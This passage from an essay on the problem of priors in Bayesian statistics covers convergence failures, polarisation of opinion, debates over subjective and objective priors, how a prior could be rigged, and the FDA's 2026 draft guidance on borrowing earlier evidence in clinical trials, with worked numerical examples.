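In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed that the problem also arises in a more ordinary task, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is unknown. A common prior for the shape is the Dirichlet process, which spreads probability around a base curve. If the base is a Cauchy curve, the posterior ranks possible centres much as it would if the errors followed that curve. Suppose the true centre is 0 but most measurements fall near −3 or 3. A Cauchy curve fits them best when its centre is near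 −2.8 or 2.8, so the posterior concentrates around one of those values, and more measurements concentrate it further.

Most published analyses use models with a fixed number of unknowns, where failures like this are rare. According to Belot, statisticians' rule of thumb is that spreading the prior over all the possibilities is enough for convergence in these models but not in models with infinitely many unknowns. An analyst who uses a model with infinitely many unknowns therefore needs a proof that the chosen prior works. Statisticians know conditions that guarantee convergence in many such models.

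### When shared evidence drives people apart

In Savage's urn example, a few red draws widened the gap between two people's probabilities, but both moved in the same direction. The same evidence can also move people in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts forecasting an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to party A, and candidates 3 and 4 to party B. The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries.

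| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Party A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before the primaries | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, before the primaries | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert thinks party A has chosen its weaker candidate and party B its stronger one. The second thinks party A has chosen the strongest candidate of all. Both followed Bayes' rule, and neither started with an extreme opinion.

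The experts disagree about whether the primary results support the claim that party A will win. The first thinks the results are 0.7 times as probable if party A goes on to win as if it loses, and the second thinks they are 1.43 times as probable. Two people polarise in this way exactly when the person who already thought the claim at least as probable has a likelihood ratio above 1 and the other has one below 1. Like dilation, this can happen only when the claim is vague enough for people to disagree about the likelihoods. "Party A wins" leaves open which of the party's candidates wins, and the experts fill in that detail differently.

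Two experts can polarise about one question without disagreeing more overall. The total variation distance between their probability distributions is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. If the first expert had started with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the distance would instead have risen from 7/24 to 1/3.

Psychologists have observed similar behaviour. In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced. In 1982 two psychologists wrote that this behaviour contrasted with "any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence. Nielsen and Stewart's example refutes that remark, but it doesn't show that the participants were reasoning well. To defend them, one would have to show that they had different background beliefs that made the same studies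 support opposite conclusions.

The election result will settle the experts' dispute. Nielsen and Stewart also ask what happens when the evidence never stops and would eventually settle every question. They assume that any finite record one person thinks possible, the other does too. Any distribution P can then be split into a part that rules out everything Q rules out and a part concentrated on something Q considers impossible:

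P = δ × (first part) + (1 − δ) × (second part)

Their consensus-or-polarisation law states that the person with distribution P must give probability δ to the two people's opinions merging, and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between those opinions rising to 1. All other outcomes together, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or never settling, have probability zero.

For example, suppose one person gives a probability of 0.3 to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over all possible chances of heads. A second person spreads the whole prior evenly, so gives an exactly fair coin a probability of zero. For the first person, δ is 0.7. If the coin is biased, the first person will gradually abandon the hypothesis that it is fair and agree with the second. If it is fair, the first person will become certain that the share of heads settles at exactly one half,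 while the second will always give that a probability of zero. The first person is therefore only 70 per cent sure that they will agree, although the second is certain of it.

Even this extreme disagreement can be harmless. If the coin is fair, both people will eventually assign a probability close to one half to heads on the next toss. The disagreement matters when the conclusion concerns an exact value, as in a test of whether a treatment has no effect at all. Such disagreement is fairly common in practice, since some analysts give the null hypothesis a positive prior probability while others only estimate the size of the effect.

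Agreement is also harder to guarantee when the evidence is itself uncertain, as with the faint strip on the home test. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extends the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to one kind of updating on uncertain evidence but finds that merging is not guaranteed for other kinds. Rational people can then be expected to keep disagreeing in many situations.

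### Certainty about one's own success

Bayesians sometimes point out that, under mild conditions, a person can be certain beforehand that they will converge to the truth. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that this shows only that Bayesians are certain they will succeed, not that they will. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair is also sure of ending up with the right answer, because they think they already have it. In the theorems, convergence happens "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Earman complained that this phrase can serve as "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

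Belot turned the complaint into an argument against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Imagine that someone reveals an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and an observer has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats a fixed block for ever. No finite stretch can settle this, because it could continue either way. Suppose the observer is open-minded, so that whatever has appeared so far, some continuations would push the probability of a periodic sequence to one half or more, and others would push it below. An opponent can then defeat the observer as follows:

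1. Reveal digits that make a periodic sequence seem more likely than not.
2. Reveal digits that make it seem less likely than not.
3. Return to step 1.

On some data sequences, the observer keeps switching between answers forever. Belot proved that such sequences are typical, in the topological sense that Freedman used. Yet the observer's prior gives the whole set of them a probability of zero, so a Bayesian has to be certain of success. Belot thinks a sensible person could pick the best method available and still suspect that it might fail, and objects that a Bayesian cannot be modest in this way. A Bayesian can still be modest about unidentified quantities, for example by admitting that tosses will never reveal a coin's denomination.

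*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) replies that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating, because they require extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of ones keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. Anyone who relied on topology to decide what is probable would have to expect such swings, which is an immodest opinion. This reply weakens Belot's claim that failure is typical, but the observer still has to be certain of success on a problem that no method can always solve.

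In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2016) answers that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity. Under this rule, if no two events in an infinite list can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, a person could treat every whole number as equally likely to be picked, giving each a probability of zero even though one of them must be picked.

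A prior that is only finitely additive can allow for modesty, in the sense of admitting that one might never learn the truth. Suppose someone gives probability one half to a coin landing heads forever, and one half to it landing heads until a randomly chosen toss and tails from then on, where each toss has probability zero of being the one chosen. They are then certain in advance that any switch will come after the first n tosses, whatever n is. Both hypotheses therefore predict any finite run of heads equally well, and the probabilities stay at one half however many heads appear. If the coin does land heads forever, the person will never find out, and they knew beforehand that this might happen. Countable additivity would rule this out, because the probability of a switch still to come would have to shrink towards zero as the heads accumulated.

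This kind of modesty doesn't help against the "loading the dice" objection, because no number of heads can change the person's prior. Elga maintains that giving up countable additivity does not make Bayesianism more vulnerable to the charge of subjectivity. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes a worse possibility, in which a person approaches certainty in a false hypothesis and can't distinguish this from becoming certain of a truth.

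According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), a Bayesian's probabilities are guaranteed to converge in every case only if the prior probabilities of what the person learns stay above some positive number. Even a fair coin violates this condition, because each toss halves the prior probability of the sequence observed so far. To guarantee convergence, a person would have to give every possibility at least some fixed minimum probability, and a minimum of 0.01 would allow at most 100 mutually exclusive possibilities.

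Questions like Belot's rarely come up in applied statistics, where few conclusions depend on how an infinite sequence continues. For a coin or a die, Freedman's theorem also provides a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's confidence. But where no such theorem applies, an analyst's certainty that the data will correct a bad prior gives other people no reason to believe that they will.

### Decisions that cannot wait

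Even when convergence is certain, people usually have to act before it happens. The critic who put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against a new treatment might need results from about 800 patients before reaching even odds. If the disease is rare and only 40 patients a year can join a trial, collecting those results will take 20 years, and doctors will have to decide how to treat hundreds of people in the meantime.

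The disagreement can also matter just as much even as the estimates get closer. Suppose 20,000 people receive a new vaccine and none of them has a certain severe reaction. A flat prior gives an estimated rate of 1 in 20,002, and the Jeffreys prior gives about half that. For 10 million future recipients, the first estimate implies about 500 severe reactions and the second about 250. After 200,000 vaccinations without a reaction, the figures would be about 50 and 25. One estimate is still about twice the other, and will be for as long as nobody has a reaction. With ten reactions among the first 20,000 people, the estimates would differ by only about 5 per cent.

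The most common of these failures is having to decide too early, because every real decision rests on a finite amount of data. Whether this matters depends on the amount of data and the stakes. A health agency that accepts at most 300 expected reactions may have to choose between the two priors long before the first reaction occurs.

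## Whether dependence on a prior is a fault

Many Bayesians accept that their results depend on the prior, since a finite amount of data usually leaves it some influence, but they deny that this is a fault. They argue that any conclusion depends on its premises, that other statistical methods need similar inputs, and that readers can replace the analyst's prior with their own.

### Priors as premises

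The philosopher Colin Howson compared Bayes' rule to deductive logic. If all ravens are black and this bird is a raven, then the bird is black. If some ravens are in fact white, the conclusion may be false, but the mistake is in the first premise, not in the logic. Howson regarded priors as premises too, so in his view a bad prior is not a flaw in Bayes' rule. In *Logic with numbers* (2007), he described the result as a logic that "does not pretend to be a theory of rationality".

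The comparison is right about the calculation. If 14 of 20 patients recover, a flat prior gives a probability of 0.96 that the recovery rate is above one half, and a Beta(1, 9) prior gives 0.50. Both results follow correctly from their premises. But a doctor who wants to know whether the treatment works can't use either result without accepting its prior. A commenter on a blog post by Gelman made the same objection, that working out what the data would imply under a certain prior is not yet an inference, because the premises also have to be at least approximately true.

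Critics can also use the analogy to state the charge of rigging clearly. An argument is circular if its author adopted a premise only because the conclusion required it, and an analyst who obtains Beta(1, 9) by working back from the posterior they wanted has done the same. The analogy does not help an honest analyst who adjusted the prior without noticing, or explain why anyone should start from one coherent prior rather than another.

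De Canson, in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that the rule and the premises can't be separated as fully as Howson wanted. On a weak reading, Bayesian updating only forbids combining a prior and some evidence with the wrong posterior, so a person could comply by giving up the prior. Howson needs a stronger reading, on which anyone who has the prior ought to adopt the posterior that follows from it given the evidence. But Bayes' rule keeps as much of the prior as the evidence allows, and de Canson asks why anyone should preserve a prior that has nothing in its favour. If that is right, justifying the rule requires justifying the prior.

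Howson supported his view by quoting the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that formal logic "does not criticise premisses". According to de Canson, Ramsey was discussing whether beliefs held at one time are consistent with each other. Ramsey thought that beliefs updated on evidence are justified only if the initial beliefs are.

### Inputs that other methods need

The second reply is that no method can go beyond the data without outside judgements. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, finds several such judgements in significance tests. To work out how many participants they need, researchers have to decide which effect sizes are plausible, which is close to choosing a prior on effect size. They also need a significance threshold, which is usually a p-value of 0.05 in psychology but five standard deviations for a major discovery in particle physics.

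Researchers also choose whether to count departures from chance in one direction or in both. In his precognition experiments, Bem counted only success rates above chance. Counting both directions doubles the p-value for Experiment 8 from 0.029 to 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

The stopping rule can have a similar effect. Suppose 14 of 20 patients recover, and a researcher tests whether the recovery rate is above one half. If the plan was to treat 20 patients, the one-sided p-value is 0.058. If the plan was to keep treating patients until six had failed to recover, the p-value is 0.032. The patients and their outcomes are the same, but only the second result is significant at the 5 per cent level. A Bayesian who uses the same prior for both designs gets the same posterior.

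The choice of model can matter more than the choice of prior. *Beyond Subjective and Objective* (Gelman and Hennig, 2017) cites Laurie Davies's analysis of measurements of copper in drinking water. Normal, double-exponential and comb-shaped distributions all fit the data well but give very different confidence intervals for the centre.

Mayo (2019), in *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I*, calls this line of defence the "dirty hands" argument. Mayo accepts that researchers make discretionary choices but denies that this puts all methods in the same position. A researcher might choose a test that is too insensitive to detect a risk, perhaps because a company would rather not find one. Whatever the motive, other people can still calculate how likely the test was to miss the risk. Mayo doubts that they can check personal probabilities in the same way, and quotes Egon Pearson, who expected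 to give widely different probabilities for the same question at different times and couldn't see how an experiment could test them.

Published priors meet this standard better than Mayo suggests. A reader can calculate how many patients' worth of data Beta(1, 9) represents and how far it moves the estimate, just as they can calculate the sensitivity of a test. Pearson's difficulty remains, because a reader can know how a prior affects the answer without knowing whether the prior is a good one.

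The philosopher John Norton questions whether the extra input has to be a probability. He holds that an analyst may use probabilities only where background facts warrant them.

This reply works best against the charge of arbitrariness. A critic who rejects Bayesian inference merely because it needs outside judgements would have to reject significance tests too. But the reply does not excuse a rigged prior, since it is no defence that other researchers can also cheat. It also does not stop honest analysts from unconsciously adjusting the prior. Bayesians already have to choose a model and decide which data to include, so the prior gives them one more thing to adjust.

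### Letting readers supply the prior

The third reply is that even if the posterior varies from person to person, the likelihood is the same for everyone. This holds for Savage's two urns, where everyone can multiply their own prior odds by the same factor of 27. An experiment on Therapeutic Touch, a nursing practice whose followers claim to feel a "human energy field", shows how the reply fails for vaguer hypotheses.

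Emily Rosa, who was nine when she designed the experiment, asked practitioners to put their hands through openings in a screen and say which hand hers was above. In the first stage, 15 practitioners gave 150 answers and got 70 right. Gronau and Wagenmakers, in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, compare the hypothesis that they were guessing with three versions of the hypothesis that they were not.

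| Prior on the success rate if they were not guessing | Bayes factor for guessing | Posterior probability of guessing, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0 to 1 | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| Above one half, mostly close to it | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| Above one half, mostly around three quarters | 26 | 0.96 |

A reader can replace the even odds, but can't work out from a published factor of 26 what the result would be for someone who expected a small effect. Publishing the likelihood for every success rate θ, which is proportional to θ^70 × (1 − θ)^80, would solve this because readers could average it over any prior they liked. With dozens of unknowns, though, they would need a joint prior for all of them, and few readers have one.

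The likelihood also depends on a model that readers may not share. Gronau and Wagenmakers treated all 150 guesses as alike, although some practitioners might have been better than others. Gelman and Hennig note that Bruno de Finetti, a leading subjective Bayesian, saw no fundamental distinction between the prior on a parameter and the model for the data, and called both of them priors.

If readers can substitute their own prior, they can remove the effects of rigging and unconscious adjustment without finding out which occurred. They still reach different conclusions from one another, so the objection that priors are arbitrary remains.

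### One rational response or several

If several priors are rational, it is unclear why one person's posterior should count as evidence for anyone else. Philosophers use *uniqueness* for the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational response, and *permissivism* for the view that it can permit several.

Uniqueness would make other people's posteriors informative, because if everyone ought to start from the same prior, a colleague's different posterior must come from different information or from a mistake. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and each knows the other's posterior for an event, knows that the other knows this, and so on, then the two posteriors must be equal. Without a common prior, a colleague's different posterior might reflect only a different starting opinion.

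Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, sees two main problems with uniqueness: people seem able to disagree reasonably about what evidence shows, and nobody has produced the one rational prior. Treating all possibilities alike does not single out one prior. After the hundred black ravens, for example, someone who began by treating every sequence of colours as equally probable still gives a probability of 0.5 that the next raven is black, while someone who treated every total number of black ravens as equally probable gives 0.99. Some defenders of uniqueness answer that a single rational response exists but is not generally available to us. That would not help a reader decide whether to trust a published prior.

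In *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, Franklin defends the older view that some probabilities are matters of logic, arguing that small disagreements about priors don't matter, that logic can show some priors to be unreasonable, and that different background information usually explains real disagreements. Berger's fuel-economy study is a difficult case for the last claim, because priors from different engineers on the same question almost never overlapped. The engineers' experience may have differed, but nobody could simply derive the right prior from it.

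Permissivists have to answer a charge of arbitrariness. Eagle imagines a scientist whose standards for weighing evidence depend on which graduate school they attended, a choice they made for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Had they gone elsewhere, they might now think the same data count against their theory. Eagle, who is sympathetic to permissivism, replies that adopting a standard means regarding it as reliable, and that there is no neutral position from which to compare standards. He admits it is unsettling for scientific rationality to depend partly on luck.

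This reply explains why the scientist may keep their own standards, but it gives a colleague from another school no reason to adopt them. The posterior can still be useful to that colleague if the prior contains information they lack. A Beta(10, 30) prior based on forty earlier patients gives them a reason to move towards the analyst's estimate. If the prior is based on a hunch, they need to remove its influence before they can learn from the trial.

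A reader can often reject a prior without settling whether only one prior is rational. Someone who thinks several priors are reasonable can still find Beta(1, 9) absurd for a treatment that nobody has tested. The dispute matters most when the priors that remain lead to different decisions.

### Objectivity without agreement

Sprenger accepts that subjective Bayesian inference does not guarantee agreement, freedom from value judgements or a uniform procedure. He argues that significance tests don't fully provide them either, and that these three things matter less for the reliability of science than critics suppose. Scientists with different training may have good reasons for starting from different assumptions, and standard procedures can encourage people to use statistics without thinking.

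Sprenger prefers two other senses of objectivity. One, from the philosopher Helen Longino, is openness to criticism that can change the result. The other is that the result stays stable when researchers start from independent assumptions. He also asks that values never take the place of evidence. A prior supported by past data or theory can meet that requirement, unlike one chosen for the conclusion it produces.

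Sprenger's main example is the precognition dispute. Because both sides wrote down their priors, they could see that they disagreed about how large psychological effects usually are. Bem and colleagues expected small effects, while Wagenmakers and colleagues cited a survey of journal articles in which substantial effects were as common as small ones. They could also argue about whether research on psychic phenomena needed a prior of its own. Sprenger doubts that a dispute over p-values would have been as productive.

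The example is good evidence for openness to criticism but weaker evidence for stability. Sprenger cites the robustness check by Wagenmakers and colleagues, but that check varied only the width of the prior and kept its Cauchy shape, so the priors it compared were hardly independent assumptions.

Openness also becomes harder to achieve as models grow. *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* by Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017) collects responses to Gelman and Hennig. In one, Gilles Celeux warns that the influence of the settings that control a prior can be very difficult to trace in a complex model. In another, Christian Robert points out that researchers can disclose only the choices they are aware of making. Sprenger's account therefore deals well with deliberate rigging in simple models, but it can miss unconscious adjustment.

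### Whether the origin of a prior matters

Asking an analyst to justify a prior assumes that its origin matters. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce rejected a similar assumption about beliefs in general. He thought that inquiry starts from real doubt, and that people have to begin with the beliefs they already hold. Isaac Levi later called the view Peirce opposed "pedigree epistemology". On that view, people must justify their current beliefs by tracing where those beliefs came from. Levi thought that only changes of belief need justification.

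This could excuse a subjective Bayesian from defending a prior. But Stewart and Sterkenburg argue in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability* that Peirce did not apply the idea consistently. In one of his examples, English people with tuberculosis travelled to Madeira. There might be statistics on how many English visitors survived their first year there, and on how many visitors with tuberculosis did, but not on English visitors with tuberculosis. Peirce said that the probability that such a person would survive the year was unknown. On Stewart and Sterkenburg's reading, if he allowed personal probabilities at all, he required statistical evidence for them.

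Stewart and Sterkenburg find the same demand in two common answers to the problem of the priors. The first requires everyone to start from a common prior, which obviously restricts where an opinion may come from. The second relies on data to bring people together. Its restriction is less obvious, but the merging theorems apply only to people who rule out the same possibilities. If rationality requires agreement, anyone whose prior falls outside the permitted group must be unjustified, however sincerely they hold it. Stewart and Sterkenburg do not say whether we should give up such demands, but a Bayesian who does so can no longer promise that rational people will agree.

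Even without these demands, Peirce's view would give little support to a rigged prior. He held that people need not defend what they really believe and should not pretend to doubts they do not have. An analyst who invents Beta(1, 9) to cancel an unwelcome result is pretending to have a belief. An honest analyst may not doubt their own prior, but a reader who does still has reason to ask where it came from.

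### Whether data can test a subjective prior

Critics could worry less about where priors come from if data could expose the bad ones. Gelman and Hennig argue that data cannot falsify subjective priors, because analysts must fix them before seeing the data and would violate coherence by changing them afterwards. For example, an analyst might assume that the order of a series of zeros and ones carries no information. If the data are twenty zeros, then twenty ones, then ten more zeros, the order plainly matters, but a strictly coherent analyst must keep ignoring it. In a reply to commenters on his blog, Gelman objected to the doctrine that a subjective prior is irrefutable because it represents, by definition, a person's own information.

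In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), Gelman and Hennig describe an alternative they call falsificationist Bayesianism, in which analysts test their models and revise those that fail. If the prior describes how recovery rates vary between fifty hospitals, the results from those hospitals can contradict it. They concede that such a test has little power if there is only one recovery rate.

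Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that a prior is a bet that can be judged against the data. In Rosa's experiment, the prior concentrated on success rates just above one half gave the results 5.3 times as much probability as the one concentrated around three quarters. Someone who had considered the two priors equally plausible would now give the first a probability of 0.84.

Robert objects that the Bayes factor between two such priors approaches a limit as data accumulate, and Gronau and Wagenmakers agree that it does. If practitioners really guess correctly half the time, the limit here is about 6.5, so testing thousands more would hardly change the comparison. Robert also objects to selecting a prior with the data and then using the same data again with that prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that they only want to compare the priors' predictions and would not go on to reuse the data.

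Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that data can favour one subjective prior over another, but this does not amount to the refutation that Gelman and Hennig want. A prior that did badly may still have been an honest and reasonable opinion, and a rigged prior can do well. An analyst who has seen 14 recoveries out of 20 can multiply the numbers of recoveries and non-recoveries by ten to get the prior Beta(140, 60), which scores almost four times as well as a flat prior on the same data. The comparison is a fair test only if the analysts chose their priors before they knew the result.

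## Disclosure, pre-specification and regulation of priors in practice

A rigged prior is easy to construct, but there is little evidence about how often analysts use one. When a reader asked Gelman in 2020 for examples of scientists who had abused the prior to get the result they wanted, he could not recall seeing any, though he added that this might only be because Bayesian methods are not very common. He suspected that a prior is a poor tool for cheating because everyone will notice it, whereas researchers can often drop inconvenient data or report only some comparisons without readers knowing.

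Several people who replied doubted that everyone would disclose their priors. One found it almost impossible to publish a prior in a medical journal because reviewers wanted "objective methods", though a hearing researcher reported that reviewers in that field had never minded. Others said that popular software lets people run a model without understanding its priors, and that in complicated models readers need the data and code as well. One had worked in the economic research department of a large southern European firm, where a common motto was to torture the prior until it "worked". The department reported every technical decision in the smallest possible type at the end of the memo.

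A prior worth only eight patients was enough to turn 12 recoveries out of 20 into an even split. Another commenter was therefore too optimistic in arguing that, with as few as twenty observations, anyone who looked would question a prior strong enough to force a result.

Analysts can also bias a prior without being dishonest. One statistician in the discussion described working with experts who reject a result because it "can't be true". The statistician usually can't tell whether the expert is relying on experience or hope, and looks for a model the expert will accept.

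Documented allegations of abuse are scarce. One commenter cited an article by Joseph Kadane as alleging a real abuse. *Call for examples*, a 2010 forum post asking for abuses of Bayesian statistics, mentions a disputed analysis in a court case. The main complaint was that someone had used one probability distribution on both sides of the equation, which sounds more like double-counting information than picking a convenient prior.

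Talpos (2026), in *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, reports that the epidemiologist Sander Greenland has reviewed studies in which priors described as "weakly informative" pushed the results heavily towards one outcome. The term has no standard definition, so readers can learn little from it about how much a prior matters. Greenland also criticised a published Bayesian analysis of vitamin E and mortality, which *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss* uses as an example of a poorly chosen prior. But a poor choice doesn't show that the analyst wanted a particular result.

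These anecdotes cannot show how common rigging is. The lack of famous cases is only weak evidence that rigging is rare, since a rigged prior and a careless one can look identical in a published paper.

### What the FDA asks of drug companies

Drug companies have an interest in the results of their trials and need a regulator's permission to sell their products. The most developed rules for choosing priors come from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January 2026 it published a draft for public comment, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The FDA had issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010, but none for drugs. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) explains that companies wanted predictable rules because trials are too expensive and slow for them to want to negotiate every decision.

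The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA would still consider other approaches after finalising them. *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group on Bayesian methods in software engineering, still called the document a draft in November.

Under the draft, a company should specify the whole prior in the trial's protocol, justify it, and send the details to the FDA early enough to get comments before the trial begins. This prevents the company from adjusting the prior after seeing the new results. It does not prevent the company from building a favourable prior out of old ones, so the FDA also makes recommendations about the search for earlier evidence:

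1. Before searching, the company writes down which kinds of study it will accept and how it will combine them.
2. It reviews all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug works less well than hoped or not at all.
3. It describes every source it used, and every source it excluded and why.
4. It explains what it did to avoid selecting the most favourable studies.

The company should also judge how relevant each source is. An old trial may have enrolled different patients, measured a different outcome, or taken place when standard care was worse. The FDA prefers data on individual patients to published summaries, because individual data let the company adjust for some of these differences. The FDA also trusts randomised comparisons more than records of patients who all received the same treatment.

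One of the FDA's examples is REBYOTA, a faecal transplant product that helps prevent the gut infection *Clostridioides difficile* from coming back. The main analysis of its final-stage trial used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier trial of the product. Both trials had a placebo group. The analysis supported the product's effectiveness, and the FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022.

REBYOTA is a fairly easy case because the earlier evidence concerned the same product and the same disease. Companies seeking approval for a drug in children often have to borrow evidence from trials in adults. The FDA's reviewers accepted this for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. They concluded that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children but has a similar underlying biology.

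### How much to borrow

Suppose half of all patients recover from a disease without treatment. In an earlier trial, 70 of 100 adults recovered on a new drug, and its manufacturer now plans to test it on 40 children. The manufacturer will claim success if the posterior probability that more than half of treated children recover exceeds 0.975.

If the company adds all 100 adults to a flat prior, it gets Beta(71, 31), which gives a probability above 0.999 before any child has taken the drug. The company could then claim success even if only 12 of the 40 children recovered, far fewer than would be expected without treatment. The FDA warns about this and recommends discounting the adult data.

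One method is a power prior, which gives each adult's outcome a fixed fraction of the weight of a child's. If the fraction is one fifth, the adults contribute 14 recoveries and 6 failures, and the prior becomes Beta(15, 7), with an effective sample size of 22.

Another method is a mixture prior, in which the children's results affect how much the company borrows from the adult data. For example, the company could give half the weight to Beta(71, 31) and half to a flat prior. Bayes' rule then shifts the weight towards whichever component predicted the children's results better. The weight on Beta(71, 31) rises to 0.83 if 28 of the 40 children recover, but falls to 0.29 if 20 recover and to 0.0004 if 12 recover.

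The FDA wants companies to work out in advance how a design would perform, usually by simulating many trials. This example is simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Prior | Recoveries needed among 40 children | Chance of success if the true recovery rate is 50% | Chance of success if the true recovery rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 27 | 2% | 70% |
| Mixture, half the weight on the adult data | 25 | 8% | 88% |
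| Each adult counted as one fifth of a child | 24 | 13% | 94% |
| All 100 adults counted in full | 12 | above 99% | above 99% |

Borrowing makes the trial more likely to detect an effective drug without recruiting more children, but it also makes an ineffective drug more likely to pass. The FDA says the right balance depends on how relevant the earlier data are, and it does not prescribe a discount. The mixture adapts to the results, but the company still has to choose the starting weights. The FDA suggests that formally consulting experts may help with such choices.

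The company should also report the prior's effective sample size. For a mixture prior, this size depends on the trial's results, so the FDA asks for it across the plausible range of results. The simulations should cover cases where the prior and the data conflict, including one where the drug does not work at all in the new population. After the trial, the company should check for such conflict and show how the results change under other priors and other amounts of borrowing.

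The FDA doesn't tell companies which software or diagnostics to use. Penn describes how analysts commonly choose a prior without a structured procedure, check on a graph whether the prior conflicts with the data, and justify it in a few paragraphs. This process is hard for others to reproduce and seldom satisfies reviewers who expect a systematic record.

### Which error rate to control

In a conventional drug trial, the company normally has to keep the type I error rate, which is the chance of declaring success if the drug does nothing, at or below 2.5 per cent. In the example, only the flat prior meets this standard.

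The FDA would let a company that borrows earlier evidence use a different standard if the agency agrees. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break from the past. They agree with the FDA's main reason for it, which is that if earlier trials show that a drug probably works, a calculation that assumes it does nothing conflicts with existing evidence.

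That reason is weaker when people disagree about whether the earlier trials are relevant. Someone who doubts that children respond like adults needs to know that a drug with no effect would have a 13 per cent chance of passing. The FDA wants the simulations to cover this case, so they should still show the figure, but a high figure would no longer rule out the design.

As an alternative, the FDA suggests calculating how often the drug works among the simulated trials that end in success. This requires another prior, the design prior, which describes how often drugs of this kind work and how well. With the prior that counts each adult as one fifth of a child, one success in eight would be false if half of the drugs tested in this way raise the recovery rate to 70 per cent and the other half do nothing. If nine drugs in ten work, about one success in 64 would be false. A company and its critics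 could therefore disagree about how reliable the same design is. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

Disagreements over priors matter more when researchers analyse the data repeatedly during a trial. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) reports simulations in which the risk of a wrong conclusion depended more on how far the parties' priors differed as the number of analyses grew. The type I error rate also rose unless the researchers adjusted for the repeated analyses.

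A familiar argument for Bayesian methods is that the posterior does not depend on when the researchers planned to stop. This is correct for a person who accepts the prior, but it does not mean that a design with many chances to declare success is as reliable as a design with one. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, adds that indifference to stopping rules has little to do with what most people mean by p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The FDA asks companies to specify the success criterion for every interim analysis and for the final one.

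### Responses to the draft

Gelman and colleagues welcome the FDA's draft and its treatment of a prior as information from before the study instead of as a personal belief. They still worry that companies could build optimistic assumptions into a favourable prior. To guard against this, they say the company should state the prior clearly, and readers and reviewers should be able to assess its influence on the result. They think the draft already handles both well but find its advice on success criteria less concrete, and they insist that the company and the FDA agree on those criteria in advance.

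They also want analysts to examine both the prior and the data model once the results arrive, and they accept that either may need revision. This is good advice for finding mistakes, but it could undo the benefit of fixing the prior beforehand. A company would have far more reason to look for faults in a prior that produced a disappointing result. Reporting the planned analysis next to any revised one would at least let reviewers see what the revision changed.

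Industry groups mostly asked the FDA for broader permission and less paperwork, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, wanted the agency to treat Bayesian methods as a general framework, not a special tool for children and rare diseases, and to require no more documentation for Bayesian trials than for conventional ones. However, a company that borrows evidence has made choices that a conventional trial does not involve, and reviewers can't judge those choices without a record of them.

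The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represents large drug companies, argued that noninformative priors need less justification because they contain few assumptions. This is often true when there are plenty of data. But the FDA points out that such a prior can strongly affect an estimate when the data contain little information about the quantity, as happened with flat priors on climate sensitivity.

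Other comments were about the evidence itself. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the FDA not to treat all children as one group, since adult data may be much more relevant to a teenager than to a small child. The Duke Margolis Institute for Health Policy warned that companies cannot always share raw data, complete datasets or algorithms. Without them, reviewers may be unable to repeat the analysis, and disclosing the prior becomes less useful.

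People also disagree about whether the FDA will enforce its own advice. Talpos reports that Greenland expects exceptions, because the agency has made them before. Pavlos Msaouel, an oncologist who has run company-funded trials and accepted fees from drug companies, thinks the regulators know enough to catch anyone gaming the system. An FDA spokesperson called the agency's review "the main guardrail". John Scott, a senior FDA official, acknowledged that scientists in the same field may reasonably disagree about how to use earlier evidence, and that the agency's divisions may answer similar questions differently.

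Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its own earlier reasoning. It sometimes approved a drug on a second review with no new evidence, because it had reinterpreted the old evidence. They think formal Bayesian analysis could make the regulator's decisions more transparent too. However, the FDA would then have to justify its own priors.

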